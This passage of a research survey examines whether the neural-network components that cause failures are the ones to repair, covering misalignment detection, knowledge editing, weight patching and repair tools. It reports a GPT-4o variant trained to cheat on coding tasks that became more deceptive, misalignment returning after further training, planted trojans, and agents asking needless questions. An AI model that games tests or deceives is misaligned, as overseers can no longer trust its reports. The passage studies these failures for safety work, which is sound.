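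A grader can also give different failures the same label. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary code and other human-written text, some of the resulting models became slightly incoherent, and the grader marked some of their answers as misaligned. One of these answers gave dangerous advice about putting out an oil fire, which looks more like a mistake than malice. The toxic persona latent was not very active in models trained on this kind of data, so combining these failures with those from emergent misalignment would lower the latent's suspiciousness score.

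Comparing two models avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require failing answers. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona latent became more active even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others. In both cases, however, the researchers knew which latent to watch because they had already found it in models that failed often.

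## Is the component that causes a failure the one to repair?

A trained network has nothing like the faulty line in the fee calculator. If a model gives harmful advice because its training data contained harmful advice, the mistake is in the data and may have affected every weight that training changed. The closest equivalent to fixing the line would be to correct the data and retrain the model.

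In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) asked whether a misbehaving network contains a fault, and left the question open. For some experiments, they produced faulty networks by stopping training early. The extra errors came from too little training, which has no location in the network, yet changing a few weights corrected some errors. A network can therefore have a good place to repair without having a faulty component.

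### Neurons to blame and neurons to change

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, measured how much the place that causes a failure differs from the place to repair in three open models that write code. The models often used outdated versions of software interfaces, for example by passing a parameter called "loop" to a function that no longer accepts it. For each task, the researchers repaired the model using a description of the new interface and one correct solution. The repaired model then had to write working code without seeing the description.

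The repair changes the directions that selected MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues ranked the neurons in two ways:

- **Responsibility for the failure.** At each token the model got wrong, or only narrowly got right, they calculated how much the neuron changed the gap between the logits of the correct token and its strongest competitor. They added up the sizes of these changes.
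- **Usefulness for the repair.** They calculated the smallest change to a layer that would correct all these tokens, giving less weight to neurons that are active on unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by their contribution to that change.

The top neurons in the two rankings had an average Jaccard index of 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model and programming language. This index is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. At those averages, two sets of 100 neurons would share 26 to 33, while two unrelated sets would share about four and have an index of about 0.02. The index never exceeded 0.29 in the 1,332 cases.

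An invented example shows why the rankings differ. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and widens the gap by 1.5 logits per unit of activation, so it accounts for 3 logits. Neuron B has an activation of 3 but doesn't affect the gap. To close a gap of 3 logits, we could lower either A's effect per unit by 1.5 or B's by 1. B is easier to repair with because it needs the smaller change, although it had no part in the failure.

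The second ranking comes from Gu and colleagues' own method of calculating repairs, and they caution that it isn't a ground truth. The first ranking measures direct contributions to the output, not suspiciousness, so a ranking based on pass and fail labels might agree with the useful neurons more or less than it did.

### Calculating the repair

Their repair method, ASTRA, requires every correct token to lead its competitor by at least five logits. Let γ_t be how far token t falls short, λ_u the strength of the correction for token u, and A_tu the effect of one unit of that correction on token t's lead. The strengths then come from solving

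Aλ = γ.

Suppose two tokens are each 3 logits short, and one unit of correction raises a token's own lead by 2 but lowers the other's by 1. Solving for both corrections together gives each a strength of 3. Correcting the first token alone, with a strength of 1.5, would leave the second 4.5 logits short. Correcting the second would then remove 2.25 of the 3 logits the first had gained. In Gu and colleagues' tests, correcting one token at a time lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points.

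This repair is closed-form, meaning it calculates the change directly instead of finding it through gradual training. The equations don't account for the change's effect on later layers, so ASTRA remeasures the leads and repeats the calculation up to ten times.

On average, the models passed 66.7% of the tasks after repair, compared with 48.4% for the best existing method and 20.1% without repair. Each repair started from the original model and targeted one task, so the 66.7% combines results from separately repaired models.

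ASTRA used the responsibility ranking to choose which neurons to change, even though the ranking overlapped little with the most useful neurons. Gu and colleagues explain that a repair can work by changing many different sets of neurons. Using either of two gradient-based scores instead lowered the overall success rate, by 8 and 11 points, but made no significant difference in one of the three models. Gu and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen neurons, so we don't know how much of the success depends on having a good ranking.

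These failures involved outdated code, not misalignment. Each had a correct solution that specified the right token at every position. A deceptive answer may contain no particular wrong token, and many different honest answers could replace it, so it would be much less clear what target to use in the equations.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

The earlier evidence comes from a study of factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older open model. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer completed the sentence correctly. They then restored a few layers' MLP activations from a run without noise and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

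Next, they edited one layer at a time to make the model state a chosen falsehood. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where the editing method normally works, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

Edits had an average success of over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But success at so many layers is also a reason to doubt that a repair has to be made where the information is. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to removing an unwanted behavior. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

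Later results vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation across layers of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits still worked well in many layers where tracing effects were weak.

The location can also change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to a different layer (12, 16 or 20) for each of three ways of saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Some edits may also work less well than they seem to. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that the success rates of edits fall sharply under more realistic tests.

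### Agents that ask unnecessary questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied a behavior rather than a fact. A model told to send the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft, even though there was only one. In five models, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that controlled whether the model asked or acted. A strong shift along this direction in one layer made the models act in 72% to 100% of new cases. A milder shift did so in only 12% to 20% of cases in four of the models.

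They then trained each model on corrected answers in two ways, changing either every layer or only the layers around this location. In Qwen2.5-3B, training only the nearby layers passed all their tests on three datasets, while training every layer made the model skip too many necessary questions. In three other models, training every layer worked better. Results for the fifth model varied from run to run. They had written down two rules in advance for predicting which models would benefit from local training, and both failed.

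The obvious explanation for the questions, that the models failed to recognize clear requests, would also have led to the wrong repair in most of them. In four models, the activations correctly indicated that the request was clear, so training them to recognize this would have improved something that already worked. In the two models where the researchers changed this signal in both directions, the decision barely changed.

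### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching can point to a component that merely passes on what earlier ones computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a method for finding the weights where a behavior originates. It needs two versions of the same model, one from before the training that strengthened the behavior and one from after:

1. Choose an internal measure of the behavior, F. They used how closely the activations at one layer and position matched a direction associated with following an instruction.
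2. Run both versions on the same prompt and record F.
3. Copy one component's weights from the trained version into the original and run the prompt again.
4. Calculate how much of the difference in F this restores.

For a component c, the score is

E_w(c) = average of (F_patched − F_original) / (F_trained − F_original).

If F is 0.20 in the original model, 0.70 in the trained model and 0.25 after copying one neuron's weights, then copying that neuron restores 10% of the difference.

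For the instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in early layers, with limited overlap between the two. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring only those heads in the original model brought little of it back. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the behavior, and that the heads collect and direct what the neurons produce.

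Someone with a misaligned model and its original could try the reverse, copying the original weights back into the misaligned model one component at a time. This would test whether a component is a source of the misaligned behavior and whether restoring it fixes that behavior. But testing single components could miss a source spread across several of them. In the capital-letters example, ablating a fairly small set of early neurons made the behavior collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it.

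Patching every neuron is also slow. It took about 20 days for a model with 13 billion parameters, while a gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. But the two methods shared only 49% of their top 1,000 neurons.

### Does finding suspicious weights help with repairs?

DeepFault ranked neurons but didn't repair them. Arachne, a tool by Sohn and colleagues, does both. It considers only the weights leading into the last layer and looks for those with both a large gradient on the error and a large contribution to the output. It then searches for new values that correct the error without breaking other answers.

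Arachne corrected a misclassified image in 20%, 63% and 37% of attempts on three image classifiers. Changing weights chosen by gradient alone worked in 33% and 23% of attempts on the second and third classifiers, and changing weights chosen at random never worked. The comparison favored Arachne because it could select several weights to change, while the simpler methods could change only one.

A later tool, CARE, chooses neurons with a causal test (Sun, Sun et al., 2022, *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*). It holds each neuron at fixed values and measures the average amount of unwanted behavior, then adjusts the weights of at most the top 10% of neurons. The table averages the paper's results for three kinds of repair, and the first three columns show how much of the problem each repair removed.

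| Neurons adjusted | Unfair decisions | Planted trojans | Safety violations | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal test | 62% | 99% | 99.8% | 1.5 points |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 27% | 36% | 17.8 points |
| Random | 74% | 6% | 24% | 11.8 points |
| All | 68% | 36% | 74% | 20.1 points |

For trojans and safety violations, the causal test clearly helped. The repairs that adjusted all neurons were at a disadvantage because they had to search far more weights within the same time limit.

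Changing randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than changing the ones the causal test selected, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Losing accuracy can itself reduce measured unfairness, since a network that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally. Similarly, a language model too damaged to write coherent sentences would produce fewer convincing lies.

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to transformers that classify images. It combines Arachne's two measures with an observational neuron score. A neuron scores high if it is very active on misclassified images and its activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones. RepTran then changes the 472 most suspicious weights in the last layer's MLP.

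It corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on new images, compared with 17.1% for Arachne and 8.3% for 472 random weights. It also broke 1.5% of the answers that had been right, against 0.2% for the other two. But Arachne had changed only 11 weights on average. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore made a version of Arachne that could change as many weights as RepTran, and scored each method on both errors corrected and right answers kept:

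| Method, with 472 weights | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 0.914 | 0.814 |
| Arachne, adapted | 0.908 | 0.811 |
| Random | 0.141 | 0.189 |

Most of RepTran's advantage over Arachne therefore came from changing more weights. Both methods did far better than random selection, so finding suspicious weights did help. Yet RepTran and Arachne often chose different weights: the median Jaccard index between their selections was 0.13 across the settings tested.

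### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

If changing either of two largely different sets of weights can repair the same errors about equally well, a successful repair can't show that either set caused them. Many different changes can produce the same result on the runs used to test a repair, because a network has far more weights than the repair has requirements.

Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with correct weights of 1 and 2, and someone damages it by changing w₁ to 3. For the input (1, 1), the output is now 5 instead of 3. Restoring w₁ to 1 corrects this, but so does lowering w₂ to 0. The two repairs differ only on other inputs. For (1, 0), the second repair still gives 3 instead of 1, and for (0, 1) it gives 0, although the damaged network correctly gave 2.

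New prompts on which the suspected components vary separately are therefore a better test than more prompts like the original failures. Researchers should also try repairs elsewhere in the model, using the same training data and changing the same number of weights. If only one location allows a small repair that works on new prompts and leaves other behavior intact, that is fairly good evidence that the location matters. They could also deliberately damage one neuron and count how often repairs to undamaged neurons pass the same tests.

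A failed repair is also only weak evidence that the location is wrong, because the training method may fail even when the location is right. Zavattari and colleagues found a location that controlled the unnecessary questions in all five models, but training only the layers around it worked reliably in just one.

A repair may not need to reach the cause if the only goal is to stop the behavior. Reaching the cause matters more if the model will be trained further. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned with longer training even though the penalty still held the original latents in place.
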